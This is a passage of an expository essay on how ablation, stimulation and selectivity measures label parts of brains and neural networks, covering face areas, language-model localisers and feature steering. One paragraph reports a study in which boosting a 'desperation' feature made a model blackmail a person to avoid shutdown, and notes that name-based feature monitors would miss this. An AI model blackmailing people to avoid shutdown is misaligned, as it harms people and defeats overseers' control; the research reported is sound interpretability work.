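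The filters were ranked by how much damaging them impaired each task, so the top filters are by definition the ones that matter for that task. The two lists overlapped surprisingly little in the later layers, even though nothing in the training prevented the network from using the same filters for both tasks.

### Selectivity is a poor guide to damage

Neuroscientists can rarely rank parts of a brain by removing them one by one, so they usually choose the most selective parts and assume that these are the important ones. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) tests this assumption directly in a network whose parts can be ranked both by selectivity and by the effect of removing them.

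Lado and Dobs showed the network a standard set of localiser images and scored its parts using the face selectivity index, d′ and two statistical tests of whether responses to faces were reliably stronger. The four measures gave different estimates of how common face selectivity is. Up to 20% of the single units in a layer were face-selective by the index, but no more than 3% were by any other measure. For whole filters, d′ gave the highest proportion, up to 35%.

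They then compared each score with the damage ranking of the filters in the last of the network's 13 convolutional layers. The face selectivity index matched the ranking best, with a correlation of −0.29. A negative correlation is expected because the most important filter is ranked number one, but this one is weak. Someone who removed the most selective filters would often miss the ones whose removal does the most damage.

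This probably has at least two causes. A localiser compares a filter's responses to faces and objects, whereas the damage ranking depends on how well the network tells people apart without that filter. A filter that responded equally strongly to every face and weakly to objects would be highly selective but useless for telling people apart. Some filters may also carry the same information as each other. Removing only one of such a pair does little harm, so both rank low even if the network needs at least one of them.

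Lado and Dobs also used each of the four scores to choose 96 filters, then trained a separate program to identify 100 people from the filters' activity. The program did about equally well with all four sets. So the sets contain similar information about identity, although the scores rank the filters differently and no ranking closely matches the filters' importance to the network.

### Encoding information and using it

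Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, distinguish two kinds of representation. A part has a lower-case representation of something if an outside observer could recover information about it from the part's activity. It has a Representation with a capital R only if the rest of the system uses that information. Haxby and colleagues decoded information about objects from face-selective tissue, but the rest of the brain may not use it. Testing whether it does requires disturbing the activity and seeing what changes.

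They illustrated the problem with two encoding models of the FFA, which used the same 4,096 units in a late layer of AlexNet to predict the average response of one person's right FFA. One model could give every unit a positive or negative weight, while the other could use only positive weights and had to rely on few units. The two predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well, so by the usual standard both describe the FFA equally well.

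For each model, Prince and colleagues then switched off the 1% of AlexNet units with the largest weights, about 41 units, and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of its 1,000 categories. If both models had picked out the same "face part" of AlexNet, the losses should have fallen on the same categories, but the correlation between the two patterns of loss was only 0.149. Several of the categories with the largest losses under the model with positive weights, such as trombones and balance beams, had photographs with faces in them. Under the other model, the largest losses included container ships and poles.

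Two models can predict equally well from different units because the activity of many units rises and falls together across ordinary photographs. If two units always have the same activity, a model can put all its weight on either one and make identical predictions. But later layers of AlexNet may use the two units differently, and switching off each one will then have a different effect.

The case study limits what one can infer from successful encoding models of the FFA, including the one Ratan Murty and colleagues used to screen millions of images. Their predictions are evidence of what the FFA prefers, but little evidence of what a person would lose without it. Selectivity can still indicate how units are used in some cases. In another experiment by the same three researchers, ablating category-selective units of a network trained without labels caused selective losses. The case study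 does not show which model is right about the FFA, since nobody can remove the corresponding cells from a person and count the errors. It also uses one person's data and a network that never learned to identify people.

### A localiser for language models

The same methods apply to language models, where the labels name abilities such as language or reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the localiser neuroscientists use to find the human language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, such as "pront" and "pome". They then selected the units whose responses were most reliably stronger for sentences, and called these the model's "language units".

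They then set small fractions of these units to zero in ten models and tested the models' grasp of grammar and meaning. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random, three times for each model. Removing just 0.125% of the units, chosen by the localiser, clearly lowered performance on all three sets of tests. The drop was 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect by statistical convention, compared with 0.1 for random units. When 1% was removed, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". One produced "foxfool foolfool", but when it lost 1% of its units at random instead, it still wrote that the fox jumped over a lazy dog.

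The comparison with random units shows that the damage was not merely due to the number of units removed, but it does not show that the chosen units are specific to language. A unit on which everything in the model depends would pass the same test, as primary visual cortex would for faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A model without its language units cannot process any instruction, so it fails every task given in words, including arithmetic and logic. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason.

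They also tried localisers for two other abilities. One compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, which in people activates a network of regions for demanding tasks. The other compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs or maps, which activates regions for thinking about other minds. Removing the selected units caused the expected pattern of losses in only three of ten models for the arithmetic localiser and four of ten for the false-belief localiser.

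A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable still. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion weights, and added a stricter control, the units that the localiser ranked lowest. Removing the top 1% of units did not hurt the models significantly more than removing the controls. On a test of mathematics, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. In all three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, removing the arithmetic units did more harm than removing the units chosen for that ability.

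There were only 20 stories about beliefs, and comparing hard with easy addition and subtraction captures only a small part of mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues therefore recommend trying better localisers, which might be more successful. Units in these models can also have negative activity, so a low-ranked unit is not necessarily idle. For now, an engineer who wanted to delete an unwanted ability by removing a module, as Ngo proposed, could not rely on such a localiser to find the module.

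### Choosing units by their effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reached a more positive result by choosing units for their estimated effect on the answer instead of their selectivity. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit they calculated

estimated effect = (a₂ − a₁) × g

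where a₁ and a₂ are the unit's activity for the two problems, and g is how much the model's preference between the two answers changes for each small increase in that activity. If a unit's activity rises from 1 to 3 and g is 0.5, swapping in the second activity should shift the preference by about 1. A unit that responds very differently to the two problems but has no influence on the answer scores zero.

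Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in four domains, using six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They took the top 0.1% of units for one task, replaced each unit's activity with its value for the alternative problem, and tested the model on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

| Domain of the disabled units | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
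|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Here, unlike in the earlier experiments, removing units could impair language or reasoning separately. Models without their top language units made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason, and models without their physical-reasoning units wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. The method of choosing units probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. A localiser that compares sentences with nonsense picks out any unit involved in reading. Comparing a pair such as "the key is" and "the keys are" picks out only units that represent the difference between singular and plural, and a model can get that difference wrong and still follow the question.

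Some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which raises the average loss within domains. Shared vocabulary could also make tasks look related, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention materials. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an early model that captures the meanings of many of the same words but cannot solve the reasoning problems. Its units separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. So the divisions between kinds of reasoning seem to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

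### The Donkey Kong transistor

Testing whether a part is necessary can also produce bad labels. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the conclusions can be checked. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviour". They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and recorded whether each game would still start.

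Removing a single transistor had no effect on the three games in 1,565 cases, stopped all three in 1,560, and stopped one or two in the other 385. Some of those 385 transistors were necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and others only for *Space Invaders*, which is the same pattern as a double dissociation between patients. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

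Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and any program can use them. Suppose one transistor handles one step in addition, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs this step to start. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" correctly describes the experiment. But it also implies that a fourth game would run without the transistor, which is false if that game needs the same step. The label "handles this step in addition" is correct for all four games.

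The trouble comes from having tested only three games, each a complicated behaviour that uses most of the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They add that neuroscientists can hardly ever find a behaviour that involves only one operation of the brain. The same worry applies to any face part that researchers have tested on only a few categories. RM's cars, CK's toy soldiers and the people in natural scenes are valuable because they test further categories, as a fourth game would have tested a further behaviour of the chip.

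The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist, replies that the chip is a misleading stand-in for a brain. Engineers deliberately design computers in independent layers, so the people who laid out the transistors and the people who wrote the games did not need to understand each other's work. A single transistor therefore has little reason to correspond to anything in a game. Brains and artificial networks instead develop through many small changes to the whole system, guided by how well it performs. On this view, it is not a coincidence that researchers find cells and units related to faces, and can often change behaviour predictably by altering them.

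Training is a good reason to expect functional labels to fit networks better than chips. When Dobs and colleagues trained their network, every error in naming a person adjusted the weights of its filters, whereas the 6502 was never adjusted in response to a failure of *Donkey Kong*. But training rewards the performance of the whole network, so it does not guarantee that a given part has a simple job. Training also shaped the units that a localiser chose for reasoning about beliefs, yet they were necessary for little in particular. Jonas and Kording grant that a large brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip.

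As with the cash register, a label can hold up in new tests without explaining how the part works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. Those that cannot display video properly all have damage to the video card, so the neuropsychologist concludes that the card is necessary for video. Unlike "Donkey Kong transistor", this is a good label, because it holds for every game and a technician could use it to decide which part to replace.

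## Stimulation studies: what happens when the face part is switched on

Researchers can also activate a part to test whether its activity is enough to make a person see a face or make a network's output indicate one. This procedure is crude in a brain, because an electrode on the surface can lie over about half a million neurons, and a current excites many of them together in a pattern that no picture would produce. The current may add a false signal or only scramble the existing one.

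### Faces that changed and faces that appeared

In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford University worked with a 45-year-old man who had electrodes on his brain to locate the source of his epileptic seizures. Two of the electrodes, a centimetre apart, lay over the two face-selective regions of his right fusiform gyrus. In seven trials the researchers passed a current between these two electrodes while he looked at someone in the room, and he described vivid changes in the person's face. "You just turned into somebody else," he told one researcher. He explained afterwards that he had seen the same face with its features distorted, not another person's face.

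He saw no change in the faces in four sham trials, when no current flowed, or in three trials with a pair of electrodes 1.7 centimetres away. When he looked at a television and at the writing on a balloon, in one trial each, he noticed only slight changes that he could not describe. The current did not clearly stop him from identifying people. He misnamed one of five famous faces with the current on and two of five with it off, though five pictures are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

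Parvizi and other colleagues later studied eight more patients, and *Fast temporal dynamics* reports the results of stimulating 52 sites in the fusiform area. Stimulation distorted how faces looked at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3 of the 28 others. This difference (25% versus 11%) could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The three non-selective sites that had an effect were right beside face-selective ones, so the current had probably spread. Location predicted the effect better, since all nine effective sites were towards the back of the fusiform gyrus and none of the 21 sites further forward had any effect. The side of the brain also matters. In *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus* (2014), only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked, while stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced effects unrelated to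 faces, such as flashes of light.

These patients were mostly looking at faces already, so the current might only have disrupted normal face perception. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) tested whether it could also add a face where there was none. Their patient was a 26-year-old man in Japan with electrodes over both fusiform gyri. According to the team's account for young readers, *How Can We Trick the Brain Into Seeing Rainbows and Faces?* (2019), he looked at a black box, a ball, a sheet of paper with a Japanese character on it and a doctor's face. When the researchers stimulated his right FFA, he reported seeing a face on the box, the ball and the paper, and said that the doctor's eyes and mouth had changed. When they stimulated nearby sites that had responded to colour, he saw rainbows on all four.

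The rainbows are a useful control. If the man had reported faces because he thought the doctors expected them, or because any current in that area disturbs vision in the same way, he should have reported them at the colour sites too. However, the illusory faces were sketchy. Discover's *Facephenes* quotes a transcript in which he briefly saw two eyes and a mouth on the box, and something like a sideways cartoon character on the ball.

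Schalk and colleagues also considered the dispute about decoding. Haxby and colleagues had found information about objects in face-selective tissue, and if the brain used that information, stimulating the tissue should have changed how objects looked. Apart from the added faces and rainbows, the patient reported no such change. Schalk and colleagues concluded that some regions are "exclusively causally engaged in a single specific mental process". One man's descriptions of a few objects are limited evidence for so broad a claim, since he might not have noticed or mentioned a small change in the shape of a ball. Discover also points out that the transcript leaves it unclear whether the faces seemed to lie on top of the objects or to be part of them. If they seemed to be part of the objects, then the objects themselves had changed in appearance.

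It is also uncertain which tissue produces these effects. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom stimulating any of four face-selective sites reduced face selectivity at several distant sites, some in the other half of the brain. The face a patient sees during FFA stimulation may therefore depend on a network of regions.

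### Apples and cartoon houses

Monkeys cannot describe what they see, but they can repeat the same judgement many times, so researchers can detect smaller effects. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained monkeys to sort noisy pictures into faces and other things, and stimulated small groups of cells as the monkeys looked. Stimulating face-selective sites made the monkeys choose "face" more often, and the shift was larger at more selective sites.

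That experiment concerned detection, but a 2017 study by Sebastian Moeller, Trinity Crapse, Le Chang and Doris Tsao, *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, examined identity. Monkeys saw two pictures one after the other and reported whether they were the same. When the researchers stimulated a face patch, the monkeys often reported that two pictures of the same face were different. The effect was strong only when the electrode was close to the centre of the patch.

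Moeller and colleagues then repeated the test with other objects. The current did not affect judgements about many of them, but it did affect judgements about apples, whose outline resembles that of a face, and simple cartoon houses. In scans, cartoon houses strongly activated some of the face patches, while photographs of real houses did not. These results fit the view that face cells encode general features. They also conflict with the claim of exclusivity, at least for the monkey patches. Schalk's patient might have shown similar effects if he had compared pairs of apples.

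But the current also changed how the monkeys perceived some objects that did not activate the patch. The general-feature view is less helpful here. If a patch does not respond to an object, the brain normally represents that object mainly in other regions. Forcing the patch to fire sends later regions a signal they would not otherwise receive while the monkey looks at that object, and they may combine it with accurate signals from elsewhere. The monkey then makes a mistake, even though the patch may have had no active role in seeing the object before the stimulation. Across 14 sessions, the effect on faces depended on how face-selective the stimulated spot was, but the effects on apples, citrus fruit, pots and clocks showed no clear relation to face selectivity.

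"Face patch" is still a good name for the place where the current affects the perception of faces most, though the patch normally handles more than faces and less than everything the current affects. In a statement from Caltech, Tsao called the answer a "hybrid" of dedicated and general-purpose networks. *It is not just the category*, a study of patches that prefer bodies, likewise attributes the effects of stimulation to a complex interplay of factors.

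### An artificial network with a face region

A unit's position means nothing in most artificial networks, but AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, built one in which it matters. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an Alibaba model that takes in video, sound and text, and gave each unit a fixed place on a single flat sheet. They then fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos to reduce two errors at once:

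total error = caption error + 20 × spatial error

spatial error = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

The caption error keeps the model's descriptions of videos close to those of the original. For the spatial error, the program takes pairs of units from a small area of the sheet and measures each pair's similarity and closeness. Similarity is how well the two units' responses rise and fall together across videos, and closeness is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). If neighbours respond alike and more distant units do not, the correlation between similarity and closeness approaches 1 and the error approaches zero. The spatial error stands in for the pressure to keep connections short in a brain. The training used no face labels.

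The result, Topo-Omni, performed about as well as the original model on a test that combines images, sound and text. AlKhamissi and colleagues showed it the video clips from a functional localiser used with humans and found a cluster of 339 units that preferred faces. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the cluster's average responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human FFA. Other clusters preferred bodies, scenes, objects or written words.

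To stimulate a cluster, they first measured each unit's average activity for one category and for all the others. They then changed its activity while the model was processing a different input:

new activity = old activity + λ × (mean for faces − mean for other categories)

A positive λ (lambda) drives the units towards their typical response to faces, and a negative one suppresses them. When AlKhamissi and colleagues drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every input. Driving the units for bodies, scenes or objects also biased the model towards the matching category, but much more weakly.

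Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images had the opposite effect. The model's accuracy on faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unchanged. Suppressing the units selective for any of the other categories left its accuracy on faces nearly intact. The task required the model to recognise that a picture showed a face, not to tell people apart, although AlKhamissi and colleagues call it face identification.

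They conclude that the cluster is necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The evidence for necessity is slightly weaker than it looks, because a negative λ pushes the units' activity away from the response to faces, possibly further than any object would, instead of just removing their contribution. In later layers, this may count as evidence against a face. Fixing the units at their average activity, as Arora and colleagues did in a language model, would come closer to removing them.

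### How weak selectivity can go with a strong effect

The face units in Topo-Omni had a mean d′ of only 0.36, which means that a random face excites a unit more than a random object does about 60% of the time. Similarly, a scan of Parvizi's patient showed that the tissue under his two electrodes responded only about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, yet the current had a striking effect on his perception of faces.

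One reason is that later parts of a system can combine many weak signals. Suppose 100 units each have a mean activity of 10 for objects and 13.6 for faces, with a standard deviation of 10 (d′ = 0.36). A later layer averages them and classifies the input as a face if the average exceeds 11.8. If the units vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of only 1, so its d′ is 3.6, and objects are misclassified as faces about 4% of the time. If a researcher adds 3.6 to every unit's activity, that rises to 96%, although each unit's activity has changed by only about a third of its standard deviation.

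Real units do not vary independently, especially in a network trained to make neighbouring units respond alike. If every pair of the invented units had a correlation of just 0.1, the d′ of the average would fall from 3.6 to about 1.1, and the same push would raise the share of objects above the threshold only from 29% to 71%. A consistent push to many units can still have a large effect, but the size of the push matters more than it would if the units were independent.

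A unit's causal effect also depends on its connections, which a selectivity score doesn't measure. A unit that responds only slightly more to faces but is strongly connected to the answer "face" can have more influence than a highly selective unit that is weakly connected to later layers. Lado and Dobs found a similar mismatch between selectivity and influence when they removed filters.

### Letting a network choose where to stimulate

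If an artificial network resembles the cortex closely enough, researchers could test stimulation on the network before trying it on an animal. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, working with two macaques that had grids of electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex. They used image networks whose units had positions on a sheet. From the animals' responses to 4,000 images, they worked out where on the sheet a simulated grid would best match each real one.

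For each electrode, an image generator produced a series of seven pictures that changed gradually in the way that most affected the cells at that electrode. A monkey saw one of the seven and then chose whether it looked more like the first or the last. The researchers simulated this task in the network, picked the combinations of electrode and pictures with the largest predicted shift in choices, and tested them in the monkeys, applying a 50-microamp current on half of the trials.

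| | Monkeys | Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | Average shift in the monkeys' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2 | 0.58 and 0.53 | Not significantly above zero |
| Experiment 2 | 1 | 0.09 | Significantly above zero (p = 0.043) |

Mehrer and colleagues give no success rate, and these results do not provide one. In the first experiment, the network predicted which combinations would work better, but the stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction. In the second, the stimulation did move choices in that direction, but the predictions no longer distinguished the better combinations from the worse ones. The second monkey could not take part because the signals from its electrodes had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues also did not have time to test electrodes and pictures chosen at random, so it is unclear how much using the network to choose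 them helped.

They also simulated stimulation of face-selective places on the network's sheet and used an image generator to turn the altered activity back into pictures. In one picture, a cat's tail became a second face, and in another, a bear's face grew larger. They compare these pictures to the faces that Schalk's patient saw. But the simulated current was 1,000 microamps, 20 times what the monkeys received, and the generator can only produce what the researchers' mapping from network activity to pictures allows.

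### When the push is larger than normal activity

The strength of stimulation matters because almost any part, if stimulated strongly enough, can produce almost any effect it is connected to. Imagine a unit that responds to sunglasses and whose activity normally ranges from 0 to 10. Each point of activity adds 0.02 to the network's score for "face", and the network reports a face once the score reaches 1. In normal use, the unit adds at most 0.2 and rarely decides the answer. If a researcher forces its activity to 100, it adds 2, and the network reports a face when shown a chair. The experiment is sound, but "face unit" would be a poor name for what the unit does.

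Stimulating only a few units makes this more likely. To raise the average of the 100 invented units by 3.6 while changing only 15 of them, a researcher would have to add 24 to each of the 15, almost seven times the usual difference between responses to a face and an object. Large changes can also put a whole network into states that training never shaped, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it works on ordinary inputs.

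In the best-known example of steering a language model, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activity, in work published in 2024, the model described itself as the bridge. This supports calling it a Golden Gate Bridge feature, since it promoted the same subject that activated it. But Claude does not normally describe itself as the bridge after reading about it, so the experiment revealed the feature's role by exaggerating it.

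A researcher can guard against false labels by increasing the stimulation gradually and checking whether the effect appears within the range of activity that real inputs produce. They can also stimulate other parts equally strongly. If stimulating many of those parts also makes the network output "face", the effect comes from the stimulation itself and isn't specific to the part being labelled.

### Predicting which feature will steer

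Even a feature with a fitting name may not affect the behaviour its name suggests. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features in a language model that both respond to the word "green" and directly promote words related to green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

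The two features influenced different later features. The effective one led to features for naming colours, including one that promoted saying "green". The second led to features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked for the code for green, and suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green" fitted both features, but only their connections showed when each would affect the answer. The "John" unit of Shone and Dunlap presented the same problem, because its triggers made little sense without its effect.

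To test the idea more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one:

score = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

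| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that excite it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its most important later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Using connections improved the predictions, but they remained poor, and the test covered only ten groups. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They also tried the method on features related to desperation, in a test where an AI assistant facing shutdown can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. When they raised the activity of the candidate features, only one led to blackmail, the one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. A monitor that tracked every feature with "desperation" in its name would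 therefore mostly track features that didn't have this effect.

### Asking a model whether something has changed

Schalk's patient saw a face on the box and still knew that he was looking at a box. Topo-Omni reported a face, and its answers give no sign of such a distinction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their activity. Lindsey recorded a model's activity in response to a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey calls this concept injection. He had told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked it whether it detected one and what it was about.

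Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words. Detection worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The model missed weak injections, and strong ones often made it talk about the concept without identifying it as an intrusion, or produce garbled text.

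When the model names the concept, that is good evidence for the researcher's label, because the added activity leads to the right word in a task quite unlike the one used to find that activity. A failure to name the concept is less informative, because an injection can steer what a model writes without the model reporting any change. Similarly, a current might alter how a ball looks to a patient who mentions only seeing a face on it.

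## Illusory faces in ordinary objects

Many people see a face in a power socket, a sliced pepper or the front of a rucksack, although they know it is only an object. This is called face pareidolia, and it is useful for testing functional labels. A "face" part of the brain that responds to a photograph of a person could be responding to the eyes, skin or mouth. A socket has no real eyes, skin or mouth, so if the same part responds to one, the reason must be something else, which researchers can look for by changing the picture.

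### Pairing each illusory face with a similar object

A face cell that responds to a face-like pepper might respond to any pepper, perhaps because peppers are round. To control for this, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues paired each of 32 photographs of illusory faces with a photograph of the same kind of object, as similar as possible but without an illusory face, in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (2020). They also included 32 photographs of human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 10.0 for human faces, 6.3 for illusory faces and 0.7 for the matched objects.

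The pairing rules out explanations based on the kind of object, and it reduces differences in colour and texture. But if two dark holes make a pepper look like a face, the matched pepper probably lacks them. The face-like pepper could then produce a stronger response because of how its parts are arranged or merely because it has holes.

Wardle and colleagues scanned 16 people with fMRI and trained a decoder to tell illusory faces from matched objects, then tested it on new pictures. It succeeded in the FFA and the occipital face area, but not reliably in a region that responds more strongly to objects or in one that responds more strongly to places. The effect was small, though. Judging from the published statistics, the decoder was right about 52% of the time in the two face areas and 51% in the object area, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy in the FFA was about 66% when telling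 real faces from the matched objects.

To measure timing, they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. In 22 people, the difference between brain responses to illusory faces and to matched objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, as early as the difference between responses to real faces and to objects. This speed suggests that the illusion starts with a fast response to visual features, not a slower reinterpretation of the picture. At 160 milliseconds, illusory faces produced a response more like the one to real faces than matched objects did. By 260 milliseconds, the response to illusory faces was grouped with responses to ordinary objects.

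Even the early response was only partly face-like. Gupta and Dobs (2025) reanalysed the same MEG recordings in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* and found that, from 130 milliseconds onwards, the response to illusory faces was always closer to the response to objects than to the response to real faces. Similarly, in monkeys, objects that look like faces only weakly triggered the change in tuning that Shi and colleagues discovered.

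Wardle and colleagues point out that people continue to see the face long after the first quarter of a second. For most of that time, the overall pattern of brain activity is close to the one an ordinary pepper produces. The early response may therefore explain how the illusion begins but not why it lasts.

### The same sites with a weaker signal

Electrodes inside the brain show more precisely where the response occurs. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) recorded from 2,695 electrode contacts on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes in 44 people with epilepsy. The patients saw six pictures a second. Every sixth picture showed a human face or, in separate runs, a face-like object, and the rest showed other objects. As in the experiment by Laurent and colleagues, a once-a-second rhythm in the recordings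 meant that the response to every sixth picture differed from the response to the others.

Of the 182 contacts that distinguished face-like objects from other objects, 162 (89%) also distinguished human faces. The other 20 had weak signals and were scattered, so there was no sign of a separate area for illusory faces. In the outer fusiform gyrus, where the FFA usually lies, the two signals began at nearly the same time, after 126 milliseconds for human faces and 136 for face-like objects. But only 21.5% of the 753 contacts that distinguished human faces also distinguished face-like objects, and at the shared contacts the signal for face-like objects was 27% as large as the signal for human faces.

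The 21.5% probably understates the overlap, since the signal for face-like objects is about a quarter as large as the one for human faces and will often be lost in the noise. Even at the contacts where only human faces produced a significant signal, the sizes of the two signals were correlated (0.37). However, each contact picks up activity from many neurons, so the two signals at a shared contact could come from separate groups of cells. The sizes of the two signals at shared contacts had a correlation of 0.66, close to the 0.75 that noise in the recordings would allow, which is some evidence against separate groups.

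It is less clear why the signal was so much weaker. The patients were watching a small cross for colour changes, and nobody asked them whether they saw faces in the objects. Each face-like object may have produced a weak response, or a minority may have produced a full response when the patient happened to notice a face.

### Cells that respond to parts, people who need the layout

Neither of these studies shows which property of the object excites the face areas. Sharma and colleagues tested this in eight macaques, using the matched design with 100 illusory faces and 100 partners. They recorded from 208 sites in a middle face patch and 163 in one further forward. For each site, they calculated one d′ score comparing real faces with other objects and another comparing illusory faces with their partners.

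Sites that preferred faces more strongly also tended to prefer illusory faces more strongly, with a correlation between the two scores of 0.70 in the middle patch and 0.61 in the forward one. The preference for illusory faces was much weaker, though. Among sites with a d′ above 1 for real faces, the average d′ for illusory faces was 0.30 in the middle patch and 0.53 in the forward one. At these scores, a random illusory face evokes a stronger response than a random matched object about 58% and 65% of the time, respectively.

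Sharma and colleagues found that how convincing an illusory face looks to people barely predicts how strongly face-selective sites in monkeys respond to it. The results so far fit the idea that face cells respond to whatever looks like a face, but that idea also predicts stronger responses to more convincing faces. They showed the monkeys 200 illusory faces that people had rated from 0 to 10. On average, the ratings explained about 0% of the variation in a site's responses in the middle patch and about 2% in the forward patch. The best weighted sum of all the sites' responses explained only 2.5% of the variation in the ratings for the middle patch and 6.7% for the forward patch, although the noise in the data would have allowed up to 61% and 78%.

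People rated some of the supposed illusory faces as not very face-like, so Sharma and colleagues could compare the ten lowest-rated ones with the ten highest-rated matched objects. Both sets averaged about 3 out of 10 for how face-like they looked. The face-selective sites still responded slightly more strongly to the supposed illusory faces, with a d′ of about 0.15.

Next, Sharma and colleagues cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. This keeps the parts of the illusory face but destroys the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. They also showed each quarter alone, and compared the quarters containing the "eyes", such as egg yolks or the holes in a leather belt, with the corresponding quarters of the matched objects. They also calculated a d′ from a hundred people's ratings of the same pictures.

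| Share of the original d′ that remained | Middle patch | Forward patch | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four quarters, shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| "Eye" quarters, shown alone | 75% | 78% | 16% |

In people, shuffling the quarters lowered the average rating from 7.2 to 1.8. Most of the remaining rating seems to have come from people who mentally reassembled the picture. Those who said they never did this rated the shuffled illusory faces at 0.9, not significantly above the intact matched objects. In the monkeys, shuffling reduced the preference for illusory faces without abolishing it. It also reduced the preference at sites that were not face-selective, so part of the loss probably came from breaking up the picture in general, not from losing a face-like layout. The "eye" quarters alone preserved about 75% of the preference, even though people hardly ever saw a face in them.

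The cells' preference did not depend on anything specific to faces, either. Sharma and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each site's responses to ordinary objects, leaving out all real and illusory faces. Across sites, the predicted and actual preferences for illusory faces correlated at 0.71 and 0.76 in the two patches. Khosla and Wehbe's objection to similar work also applies here, because the network behind the model was trained on pictures that included some faces.

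Monkeys may not see illusory faces as people do. They look longer at such pictures than at matched objects, but they also look at small round things that nobody would mistake for a face. If monkeys, like the cells, don't need the layout, the cells' responses may match what the monkeys see, and the mismatch is between monkeys and people. Sharma and colleagues suggest repeating the test in human face areas. Wardle and colleagues' results do not settle the question, because their decoder could have responded to the "eyes" alone. Sharma and colleagues also averaged the monkeys' responses over 150 milliseconds, which could hide a period in which the layout mattered more.

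### What to call the cells

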